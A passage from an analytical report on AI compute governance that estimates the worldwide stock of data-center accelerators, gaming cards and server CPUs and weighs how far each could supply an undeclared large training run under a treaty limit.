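| Case 1: backward passes, with intermediate results recomputed | 100% | 36,700 | 367,000 | weights and gradients |
| Case 2: optimizer steps only | under 0.00001% | 300 | 300 | 16 TB per step |
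| Case 3: generation, s = 25% | 25% | 9,200 | 92,000 | text and occasional new weights |
| Case 3: generation, s = 50% | 50% | 18,400 | 184,000 | text and occasional new weights |
| Case 3: generation, s = 75% | 75% | 27,600 | 276,000 | text and occasional new weights |

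## How much computing power is in data-center accelerators already sold?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold data-center accelerators with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days needs 367,000 H100s, less than 2% of that stock. If governance starts with chips not yet built, all of this hardware is legacy.

### The worldwide total

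Published totals differ mostly because they cover sales up to different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) gave more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, using Nvidia data that ended in October 2025. In May, Epoch AI put sales at about 16 million through September 2025 and about 20 million through December. An increase of about 4 million is plausible for a single quarter, since Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments of 4.5 million in the last three months of 2025, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google.

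The unit matches the one in the table of needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The ratio is usually nearly the same with the 16-bit speeds that Scher and colleagues use.

The stock has grown a lot since December 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Starting from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, that rate implies sales of about 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the first three quarters of 2026, and a total near 42 million by the end of September. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would also take the 16 million of September 2025 to about 42 million. Both analyses use Epoch AI's sales data,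 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Growth may also have dipped, since Nvidia had recognized no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI.

The legacy stock can grow quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The chips shipped in that third quarter were enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

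### Which chips make up the stock

The table sums Epoch AI's January 2026 median estimates for each quarter. The counts start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other makers. They stop around the end of October 2025 for Nvidia and Google, which is why the total falls short of 20 million. The Amazon row includes a later correction. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of sales of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after considering Amazon's disclosures.

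| Accelerator | Chips sold (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 | 26% |
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper, slowed for export to China) | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 37% |
| Google TPU v4, v4i and v5e | 2.7 | 0.07 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 3% |
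| Google TPU v5p, v6e and v7 | 3.0 | 0.5 to 2.3 | 2.6 | 15% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1.1 | 7% |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 4% |
| All | 19.6 | | 17.3 | |

Most of this "legacy" computing power is new. Blackwell had been on sale for about a year and already made up more than a third of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the worldwide stock tripled during 2025, so makers sold about two thirds of the year-end stock that year. If the projection of 42 million is right, they sold half of the September 2026 stock in the previous nine months. The H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

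The oldest designs (the A100 and A800, the first three TPUs in the table, and Amazon's first-generation chips) make up about a quarter of the chips but only 6% of the computing power. A verifier who had to inspect or retrofit chips one at a time would therefore do well to start with Blackwell chips, each of which is eight times as fast as an A100. All the A100s and A800s in the table together fall short of the 367,000 H100-equivalents that a 10^27 run needs, but a ninth of these chips would be enough for a 10^26 run.

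The table leaves out A100s that Nvidia sold before 2022, along with older models, but this probably makes little difference. A100 and A800 sales in 2022 came to 230,000 H100-equivalents, so even if Nvidia had sold as much in each of the two previous years, the table would be missing fewer than 500,000.

Hopper and Blackwell, the generations with confidential computing, account for about 64% of the computing power in the table. New firmware might therefore bring a large part of the legacy stock under some form of governance if the owners installed it. The A100s would need external devices.

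### How the estimates work

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes working backward from Nvidia's revenue:

units = (revenue from AI computing × hardware's share × the chip's share) / average price

Nvidia reports its data-center revenue every quarter. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware, takes the split between chip generations from Nvidia's earnings commentary, and collects prices from the press and analysts. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Dividing that by Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the version Nvidia sells in complete systems gives 262,000 to 333,000 GPUs, or 0.66 to 0.84 million H100-equivalents.

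Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures are close, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's number, perhaps because its assumed prices are too high or because cheaper versions made up more of the sales. If Huang's number is right and the chips were all as fast as Epoch AI assumes, the table understates Blackwell by about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what a 10^27 run needs.

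Epoch AI uses different methods for the other makers, some much rougher. For Google, it estimates what the company pays Broadcom and divides by a price per chip, which it estimates from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of volume and warns readers not to take the error ranges literally. It has the least confidence in its Amazon figures, which the March revision cut by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents.

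Epoch AI gives 90% intervals where it can. Most run from a third below the median to half above it, but those for Nvidia are narrower. Errors in different quarters probably don't cancel, because a mistaken price affects several quarters in the same direction. If every Blackwell estimate were at the low end of its interval, the total would be 5.5 million H100-equivalents, and if every one were at the high end, it would be 7.5 million. An error of that size is large in absolute terms but hardly affects a comparison with a training run that needs 0.04 or 0.4 million H100-equivalents.

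Counting known clusters instead of sales would give a far smaller total. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which relies on public disclosures, operators' documents and analysts' estimates, found 460,904 Hopper GPUs in operation in July 2026, about a tenth of what Nvidia had sold, and 41,208 A100s, about 4% of sales since 2022. National supercomputing centers publish exact numbers, but private fleets are much larger and harder to observe.

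### Who owns the stock

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and Meta had 2.3 million. That leaves roughly 7 million for the other three combined.

This concentration helps a US regulator, which could order five US companies to account for most of the legacy stock from their own purchase records. The stock is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

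These facts are less comforting to a treaty partner, because the government that would have to give the assurance would also have authority over the companies that hold the hardware. A 10^27 run would use about 7% of Google's accelerators and a 10^26 run less than 1%, so a company of that size could supply either without buying more chips. A verifier would therefore have to look at how the company uses its accelerators.

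The 29% of the stock outside the five comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. About 2 million of those are in China and about 0.6 million are at xAI, which leaves perhaps 3 million with smaller cloud companies, other businesses, governments and universities. Much of that is for rent, but a customer who rented tens of thousands of accelerators for three months would stand out in the cloud company's billing records.

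Buying the chips is expensive, but a state or a large company can afford it. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per GPU. At that price, the 36,700 H100s needed for a 10^26 run cost $0.9 billion, and the 367,000 needed for a 10^27 run cost $9.2 billion, before servers, networking and buildings. In late 2025, the world's chipmakers shipped the smaller quantity about every eighteen hours and the larger one about every week.

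### How long accelerators stay in service

Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia accelerator typically lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This has little effect so far because most of the computing power is in recent chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents, about 0.3 million come from 2022 chips and about 1.3 million from 2023 chips, compared with roughly 5 million from 2024 and 13 million from 2025.

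Service life will matter much more later in the decade. If owners scrapped every accelerator after three years, about 13 million H100-equivalents of the end-2025 stock would remain at the end of 2027 and none at the end of 2028. With a six-year life, the stock would hardly shrink before the end of 2029, and 13 million would still be running at the end of 2030. This difference is far larger than any error in the sales estimates.

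Breakdowns would reduce the stock more gradually. If, for illustration, 10% of accelerators failed beyond repair each year, 73% would be left after three years. That is 14.6 million H100-equivalents, 40 times the number needed for a 10^27 run.

#### The dispute over depreciation

Owners might also retire accelerators that still work, because newer ones are cheaper to run. Investors have argued about how soon this happens, because assuming a longer life raises reported profits. A company that buys a $25,000 chip and expects to use it for three years records an expense of about $8,300 a year, compared with about $4,200 a year if it expects to use it for six.

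Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, says that large technology companies are depreciating their chips over too many years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, replied that such fears are overblown. It said that newer software makes the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, that older chips can handle much of the work of serving customers, and that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. It also expects Chinese buyers to keep absorbing older chips.

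Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Alpine Macro's view. Prices for an hour of GPU time rose by about 30% between January and May, according to Epoch AI, which would be unlikely if there were a glut of worthless hardware. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion per year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, the largest Hopper installation that Air Street Press tracks. Researchers also still use the A100 heavily. Air Street Press projects 15,327 mentions of it in research papers in 2026, nearly the same as in 2025 and more than for any other chip, while mentions of its predecessor, the V100, fell by a third. However, papers lag behind purchases, and high rental prices show only that computing power is scarce now. If supply caught up with demand, owners would probably retire the least efficient chips first.

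The A100 is far less energy-efficient than its successors. According to Epoch AI's data, it has a maximum power of 400 watts, or about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100 and 475 for the B200. A company that serves customers at a thin margin might scrap its A100s, but an operator who wanted to hide a training run could afford the electricity. A 10^26 run would take about 116,000 A100s, which would draw 47 megawatts, or about 93 with the servers, cooling and other equipment. Over 90 days, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $16 million, $10 million more than for the same run on B200s. That is little compared with the $1.4 billion that the A100s cost when new.

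A verifier has reason to worry whichever side is right about depreciation. If accelerators hold their value, they stay with their original owners for longer. If they lose it quickly, large numbers of working chips go on sale at low prices, and the purchase records linking them to five big companies go out of date. Only destroying retired chips or recording every resale would keep them out of ungoverned training.

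### Supply against need

The table compares several parts of the stock with the needs of a 90-day run at 35% utilization.

| Pool | Size (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by September 2026 (projection) | 42 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Running at the end of 2025, low estimate | 12 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
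| Owned outside the five largest companies | 5.8 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Hopper, including H20 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| A100 and A800 sold since 2022 | 0.3 | 11% | 115% |

The third row allows for installation delays, since chips take weeks or months to go from the factory into a working data center. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

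Nearly all of the running hardware was already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the AI labs of Google and Meta had roughly 15% of the world total, and that the five leading developers (those two labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) probably had less than half of what was running. That leaves at least 6 to 8 million H100-equivalents for everything else, including smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, robotics and biology. Very little of this remainder is likely to be idle. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated in June that demand for AI-generated text was growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to produce it was growing three- to fourfold.

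A tenant looking for 367,000 H100-equivalents would therefore have to outbid existing users for about 5% of the hardware outside the five developers, and sellers would notice. A tenant looking for 36,700 would need about 0.5%, which a single large contract might cover. Long contracts further reduce the amount on offer. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents on terms that keep the same chips in its service for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Commitments are much less of an obstacle for an owner, who can reassign accelerators by giving up whatever income they were earning.

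The chips also have to be concentrated, because 5 million H100-equivalents spread over thousands of server rooms are of little use for training. Several legacy clusters are large enough on their own. Air Street Press lists 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, about 66,000 H100-equivalents at Tesla's Cortex, 49,152 GPUs in Meta's generative AI clusters and 42,000 H200s at a CoreWeave site. Any of these could complete a 10^26 run within 90 days at 35% utilization, though none could complete a 10^27 run in that time. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, with 23,536 Hopper chips, would need about 140 days for 10^26. It has three times the 7,300 H100-equivalents that an operator would need to exceed a limit of 10^26 by a fifth.

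Older accelerators are less useful for generation than these counts suggest. Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to serve AI agents, which generate text over many steps, grew 4.6-fold. As newer chips joined the fleet, the average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as good at this work. An operator who offloaded generation to Hopper GPUs or A100s would need more of them than the H100-equivalent count implies, and the difference would be largest for the designs that owners are most likely to sell off.

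## How much could consumer graphics cards add?

Desktop graphics cards, bought mainly for games, add up to roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, a little over half of the data-center stock at the end of 2025. Most proposals leave these cards out, so nearly all of them would stay ungoverned after any coverage date. Their total computing power is a poor measure of the danger because the cards are spread across millions of homes. The fastest few percent of the cards, and how low the limit on training is, matter more to a verifier.

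### How many cards there are

Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to market analyst Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). These counts exclude the graphics chips in laptops, which would make poor training machines.

The number of cards in use is harder to find, because Peddie sells that estimate as part of a $3,000 report. His public forecasts differ a good deal. In December 2025, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast 152 million cards in use by the end of 2029. The next summer, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecast 193 million by the end of 2030. For today, 150 million seems a reasonable round estimate, equal to a little over three years of sales at the 2025 rate, though the true figure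 could easily be 100 or 200 million.

Consumer graphics cards vary widely in speed. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card of 2022, can perform about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the parts of the chip that do neural-network arithmetic. That is a third of an H100's speed, the ratio that Baker and colleagues use for high-end gaming cards. The newer RTX 5090 reaches 0.42 H100-equivalents, but the popular RTX 5070 reaches only 0.12 and the older RTX 3060 about 0.05. Applying Baker and colleagues' ratio to all 150 million cards would give 50 million H100-equivalents, more than four times too many.

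The mix of models comes from Steam (2026), Valve's store for PC games, which surveys its users' hardware every month. The table divides 150 million cards among the desktop models in the January 2026 survey according to their shares, then multiplies the number of each model by its peak 16-bit speed.

| Desktop cards | Share of surveyed systems | Cards (millions) | H100-equivalents per card | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) |
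|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 and 4090 | 1.1% | 2.6 | 0.33 to 0.42 | 1.0 |
| RTX 3090 and AMD RX 7900 XTX | 0.9% | 2.1 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.3 |
| RTX 5080, 5070 Ti, 4080, 4080 Super and 4070 Ti Super | 4.8% | 11 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Other RTX 40 and 50 cards | 18% | 42 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Other RTX 20 and 30 cards | 19% | 45 | 0.04 to 0.14 | 3.1 |
| Older Nvidia cards and other AMD cards | 20% | 47 | under 0.08 | 0.7 |
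| All | 64% | 150 | 0.08 on average | about 11 |

The survey covers only users who opt in. TechPowerUp suspects a bug in its memory figures (*Steam Hardware Survey*, 2026), since the share of 16 GB cards fell by more than nine points in November while the list of models hardly changed, so the table relies on model names. The mix of countries also swings. The RTX 5070 was in 9.42% of systems in February (3DTested, 2026) and 5.86% in September, compared with 3.68% in November. Schräer notes in *GeForce RTX 5070 ist wieder beliebteste Steam-GPU* (2026) that both peaks came with unusually large changes in the number of Chinese participants. The change in January was smaller.

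These faults matter less than the uncertainty about the number of cards. Steam's September shares give an average of 0.085 H100-equivalents per desktop card, compared with 0.076 in January. At the lower average, 100 million cards provide 7.6 million H100-equivalents, and at the higher average, 200 million provide 17 million. AMD's speeds are the least reliable part of the conversion, but Nvidia had about 90% of the market in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*.

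Sales figures suggest that the true total is probably above the bottom of this range. About 80 million cards shipped between January 2025 and September 2026. If all of them had been RTX 50 models, at an average of 0.13 H100-equivalents each, they alone would add up to 10 million H100-equivalents. But in September, Steam found RTX 50 models in only 27% of systems with desktop cards, which is 41 million cards if 150 million are in use. The gap could mean that more than 150 million cards are in use, or that makers are still shipping many older models. Some of the missing cards may also be in offices and servers where nobody plays games, which a verifier would most want to know about.

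Steam usage also suggests a rough minimum number of cards for the two fastest models, the RTX 4090 and 5090. 3DTested reports more than 36 million people using Steam at the same time. If 1.1% of their machines have one of these models, that is about 400,000 cards, or 150,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's accounts set only a loose upper limit on graphics card sales. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes a filing with $8.2 billion under "Edge Computing" and no separate line for gaming. At the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999, that revenue would equal about 4 million cards in the quarter. Actual sales of top cards must be much smaller, since the average card sold for about $730 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Peddie.

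### From peak speed to usable speed

Gaming cards have enough memory in total, but it is split into small pieces with slow connections between them. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, which is 72 GB per H100-equivalent, nearly as much as the H100's 80 GB. Its memory speed is also roughly in proportion to its computing power. Nvidia's NVLink carries data out of an H100 at 450 GB per second. The RTX 40 and 50 cards lack NVLink and send data through the computer's expansion slot, at about 32 GB per second for an RTX 4090.

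The optimizer's data for a model with two trillion weights would take up 24 TB. That would fill 1,000 RTX 4090s, or 250 machines with four cards each, before the operator stored anything else. Those machines would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token. An operator could buy the network equipment to do this, but that would amount to building a data center out of gaming cards.

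A data center built from consumer cards would be inefficient. The RTX 4090 and 5090 both draw about 1,350 watts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice as much as an H100 and slightly more than an A100. The RTX 3060 draws about 3,300 watts. At 35% utilization, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 110,000 RTX 4090s in about 28,000 four-card machines. The cards alone would draw 50 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps 100. The same run would need about 4,600 standard servers with eight H100s each.

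An operator who wanted to use the cards already in homes would also have to recruit roughly a hundred thousand owners, any one of whom could reveal the run. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness because they depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A run scattered across home cards would have a very large number of accomplices.

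### Training on one machine

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, tested how far software can make up for the weaknesses of gaming cards. They wrote a training program for such cards in a single machine and used it on models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. To save memory, the program discards most intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. It also moves the optimizer's data, and if necessary the weights and gradients, to the computer's main memory, and fetches each layer just before the card needs it. Most of the matrix arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers.

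Recent gaming cards also cannot send data directly to each other, so when several work together, every exchange goes through main memory. Schultheis and Alistarh found that keeping a copy of the weights in main memory reduced this traffic, because the cards could reread the copy instead of collecting pieces of the weights from each other each time.

The program works well on consumer cards. Four RTX 4090s trained a 32-billion-weight model at 3,400 tokens per second and 51% utilization, compared with 29% utilization on the L40S, a professional card. A single RTX 4090 trained a 7-billion-weight model at 4,300 tokens per second and 61% utilization. Even the RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB of memory, could train a model of that size, at 70% utilization.

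These percentages seem to refer to the cards' 16-bit speed, although most of the arithmetic was 8-bit. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so training a model with 32 billion weights at 3,400 tokens per second takes about 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is about half the 16-bit speed of four RTX 4090s and a quarter of their 8-bit speed.

So the assumption of 35% utilization is fair to gaming cards, at least within one machine. But such a machine performs only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would need nearly 20,000 of them, even if the network caused no losses. Schultheis and Alistarh's experiments don't go beyond one machine, and their largest model has 32 billion weights, about a sixtieth as many as a two-trillion-weight model. Training even that model on a trillion tokens would take one machine more than nine years.

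Most gaming computers could not do what the test machines did. The 7-billion-weight model on the 16 GB card needed about 54 GB of main memory, and only about 5% of the systems in Steam's September survey had 60 GB or more. The program also needs an RTX 30 or newer card, and its 8-bit mode needs an RTX 40 or 50.

### Training across the internet

Suppose 1,000 such machines, each in a different home, trained the 32-billion-weight model together. If each step used 4 million tokens, every machine would finish its share in just over a second. It would then have to send its gradients, which come to 64 GB at two bytes per weight. Uploading them at 100 megabits per second would take 85 minutes.

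Researchers have therefore looked for ways to exchange results less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of machines train on its own for many steps and then averaged the changes to the weights. With eight groups and models of up to 400 million weights, they cut communication by a factor of 500 without losing quality. With the same reduction, the 1,000 homes would train for ten minutes between exchanges that each take 85 minutes. A gigabit connection would cut each exchange to a tolerable length of under nine minutes, but few homes can upload that fast. Compressing the data would shorten the exchanges further.

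The method has worked outside the laboratory. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than 10^26. Its machines were servers with eight H100s each, in data centers with good connections, so the run is evidence that training can work over long distances but doesn't show whether gaming cards would work. The run is also two years old, and the gap to the frontier may have narrowed since.

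Generation suits scattered hardware better than training steps do, because the machines return only text. In 2025, Prime Intellect used outside contributors' machines to generate attempts for the reinforcement learning of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, while a central cluster did the training steps. A model of that size fits in the memory of two RTX 4090s at one byte per weight. A two-trillion-weight model needs 84 of them in one place with a decent network, so individual gamers couldn't run it, but someone with a warehouse of cards could. If generation took a quarter of the compute in a 10^26-operation run, it would need about 28,000 RTX 4090s, or more if utilization fell during generation.

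### Prices and supply in 2026

On paper, gaming cards are the cheapest source of training compute. An RTX 5090 at list price costs less than $5,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia has charged an average of $25,000 for a Hopper GPU. The cards for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $175 million, and those for a 10^27 FLOP run about $1.75 billion.

Few people can buy at list price, however. Even the mid-range RTX 5070 was selling far above its $550 list price in October, according to *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026). Data centers have taken up so much memory production that graphics cards have become expensive to build. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that shipments fell by 9.9% in the third quarter, compared with average third-quarter growth of 13.6% over the past ten years. Buyers had also bought earlier to avoid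 higher prices. Shipments of data-center GPU boards rose by 29% in the same quarter. Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue grew by 42% in a year when the whole market shipped 6.6% fewer cards. This fits with steep price increases, though the category may include much besides gaming.

The shortage also affects older models. TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* (2026) reported a rumor in the spring that manufacturers would bring back the RTX 3060, a card from 2021, because data centers were taking the newer chips and memory. Peddie expects shipments to keep falling, to 33.6 million cards in 2028.

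Anyone buying enough RTX 5090s for a large training run would be conspicuous, because they would need a large share of production. In Steam's surveys, the RTX 5090 made up between 2% and 4% of RTX 50 cards. If the same held for all sales, makers would have shipped roughly 220,000 to 450,000 of them in the third quarter. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 87,000, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 870,000, which is six months to a year of production at that rate.

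The US government also limits exports of the fastest gaming cards as potential AI hardware. Its October 2023 rules restrict sales to China of chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 (330 × 16), so Nvidia made a slower version for the Chinese market.

In late 2023, workshops in China were rebuilding RTX 4090 gaming cards with compact coolers so that several would fit in a server. Nvidia's license for its gaming-card drivers has forbidden most data-center use since 2017, but that would not stop anyone willing to break a treaty. It is unclear how many gaming cards are now used in servers, and Steam's survey would miss them.

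### What the cards could supply

The table compares parts of the consumer stock with the needs of a 90-day run at 35% utilization. Every row except the last describes hardware already sold.

| Pool | Size (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desktop cards, high estimate | 17 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| All desktop cards, middle estimate | 11 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
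| All desktop cards, low estimate | 7.6 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| RTX 5090 and 4090, middle estimate | 1.0 | 4% | 38% |
| RTX 5090 and 4090, floor from Steam users | 0.15 | 25% | 250% |
| RTX 5090s sold in one quarter | 0.09 to 0.19 | 20 to 40% | 200 to 400% |

A government or a very large company could perhaps collect enough top consumer cards for a 10^26-operation training run over a year or so, if it paid the market price. A 10^27 run would need more than a third of all the RTX 4090s and 5090s in the world, which looks out of reach. A buyer with that much money would find it easier to use data-center accelerators, which come with fast links and purpose-built servers.

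Consumer cards matter more when the limit on training is low. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would prohibit, needs about 1,100 RTX 4090s for 90 days at 35% utilization, or about 800 at the speed that Schultheis and Alistarh measured. At list price, the cards cost less than $2 million, and they would fit in a small warehouse with a one-megawatt supply. At the measured speed, two four-card machines could reach 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, and Scher and colleagues would start to oversee training at that level.

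### Whether rules should cover them

The case for requiring a governance mechanism in new gaming cards rests on these low limits. The requirement is also possible because one company designs about nine in ten of the chips. It could cover only the fastest models, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, which make up less than 2% of desktop cards but have about 8% of the computing power.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an operator could switch to the next tier. The five models in the table's third row together have more than twice the computing power of the two fastest, at about the same list price per H100-equivalent. An RTX 5080 has only 16 GB of memory and a bit over half the speed of an RTX 5090, so the operator would need more machines and space. But a rule that only forced an operator to buy 160,000 cards instead of 87,000 would not help a verifier much. To help more, it would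 have to cover many ordinary gaming cards.

The mechanism would then burden many people who have nothing to do with AI. Makers would have to put it into tens of millions of cards a year, most of which will never be used for training. Each card would give an outside party some power to check or limit a private computer. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, which is part of why they leave smaller activities alone. The mechanism would also be a target for the people who unlocked Nvidia's mining limiter, and it would not affect the 150 million cards already in use.

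Regulating large collections of cards of any type seems a better option. Scher and colleagues already propose this, since their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to gaming cards that work together. Sellers could report orders of hundreds of cards without any change to the cards. This would probably catch someone assembling 100,000 cards but might well miss someone who bought 1,000 from many shops over a year, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to rely on informants and inspections to find the smaller collections.

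## What could server CPUs contribute?

Server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run websites and databases, would add little to computing gradients, but they could do all the optimizer steps of a frontier run. There may be 120 million of them in use, but their combined peak speed is probably only about that of 2 million H100s. The CPUs inside every accelerator server already have enough speed and memory for the optimizer steps.

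### One CPU compared with one H100

Any recent server CPU can do neural-network arithmetic with vector instructions, which apply one operation to a short row of numbers. Since 2023, Intel has also built a matrix unit into each core of its main Xeon CPUs. The unit, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), multiplies blocks of numbers at once, and Intel markets it for training as well as running finished models. According to Intel, it performs up to 1,024 16-bit operations per core in each clock cycle, 16 times as many as the company's vector instructions.

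The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and a base clock of 2.0 GHz, according to Supermicro's *CPU Information*. Its peak speed at that clock is 128 × 1,024 × 2.0 × 10^9 ≈ 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 0.27 H100-equivalents, about the same as a fast gaming card. With all cores running at their 3.2 GHz maximum, it could reach 0.42 H100-equivalents, but CPUs usually slow down under heavy matrix work.

AMD's server CPUs have no matrix unit yet. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* places the first one in Zen 7, the generation after the current one. The fastest current model, the EPYC 9996, relies on vector instructions. If each core does 128 operations per cycle, as two 512-bit vector units allow, its 256 cores reach 84 TFLOP/s at the 2.55 GHz base clock that Tom's Hardware lists.

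| | Nvidia H100 | Intel Xeon 6980P | AMD EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 262 | about 84 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 845 | 1,638 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 500 | 600 |
| Watts per H100-equivalent | 700 | 1,900 | 7,100 |

The CPU bandwidth figures are the number of memory channels times the transfer rate times 8 bytes per transfer. Intel lists 12 channels at 8,800 million transfers per second for the Xeon, and AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists 16 channels at up to 12,800 million for the EPYC.

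Most published comparisons show a much wider gap. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Nvidia's GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to a Grace CPU, the GPU is 330 times as fast as the CPU. The ratio was 136 in an A100 server and 60 in the generation before that. None of those CPUs has AMX. The CPU speeds also seem to be for 64-bit numbers and the GPU speeds for 16-bit numbers, which would exaggerate the gap by a factor of two to four. Even after that correction, an ordinary CPU without a matrix unit is roughly a hundred times slower than an H100.

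### All the world's CPUs

Manufacturers sell very roughly 13 million servers a year. If each stays in use for five years, the whole fleet is about 65 million servers, with perhaps 120 million CPUs, since many servers have two.

AMX has been on sale for less than four years, and AMD's and Arm's server CPUs lack it, as do the Xeons that Intel builds from many small, efficient cores. Suppose that a quarter of the CPUs in use, 30 million, have AMX, and that a typical one has 32 cores at 2 GHz. Each would reach 66 TFLOP/s, or 0.066 H100-equivalents, and together they would provide 2.0 million H100-equivalents. The other 90 million CPUs, at about 5 TFLOP/s each, would add 0.45 million. The total of about 2.4 million is an eighth of the accelerator stock at the end of 2025. The total would be a little over 1 million with half as many AMX chips and 24 cores in each, and nearly 5 million with 45 million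 AMX chips and 48 cores in each.

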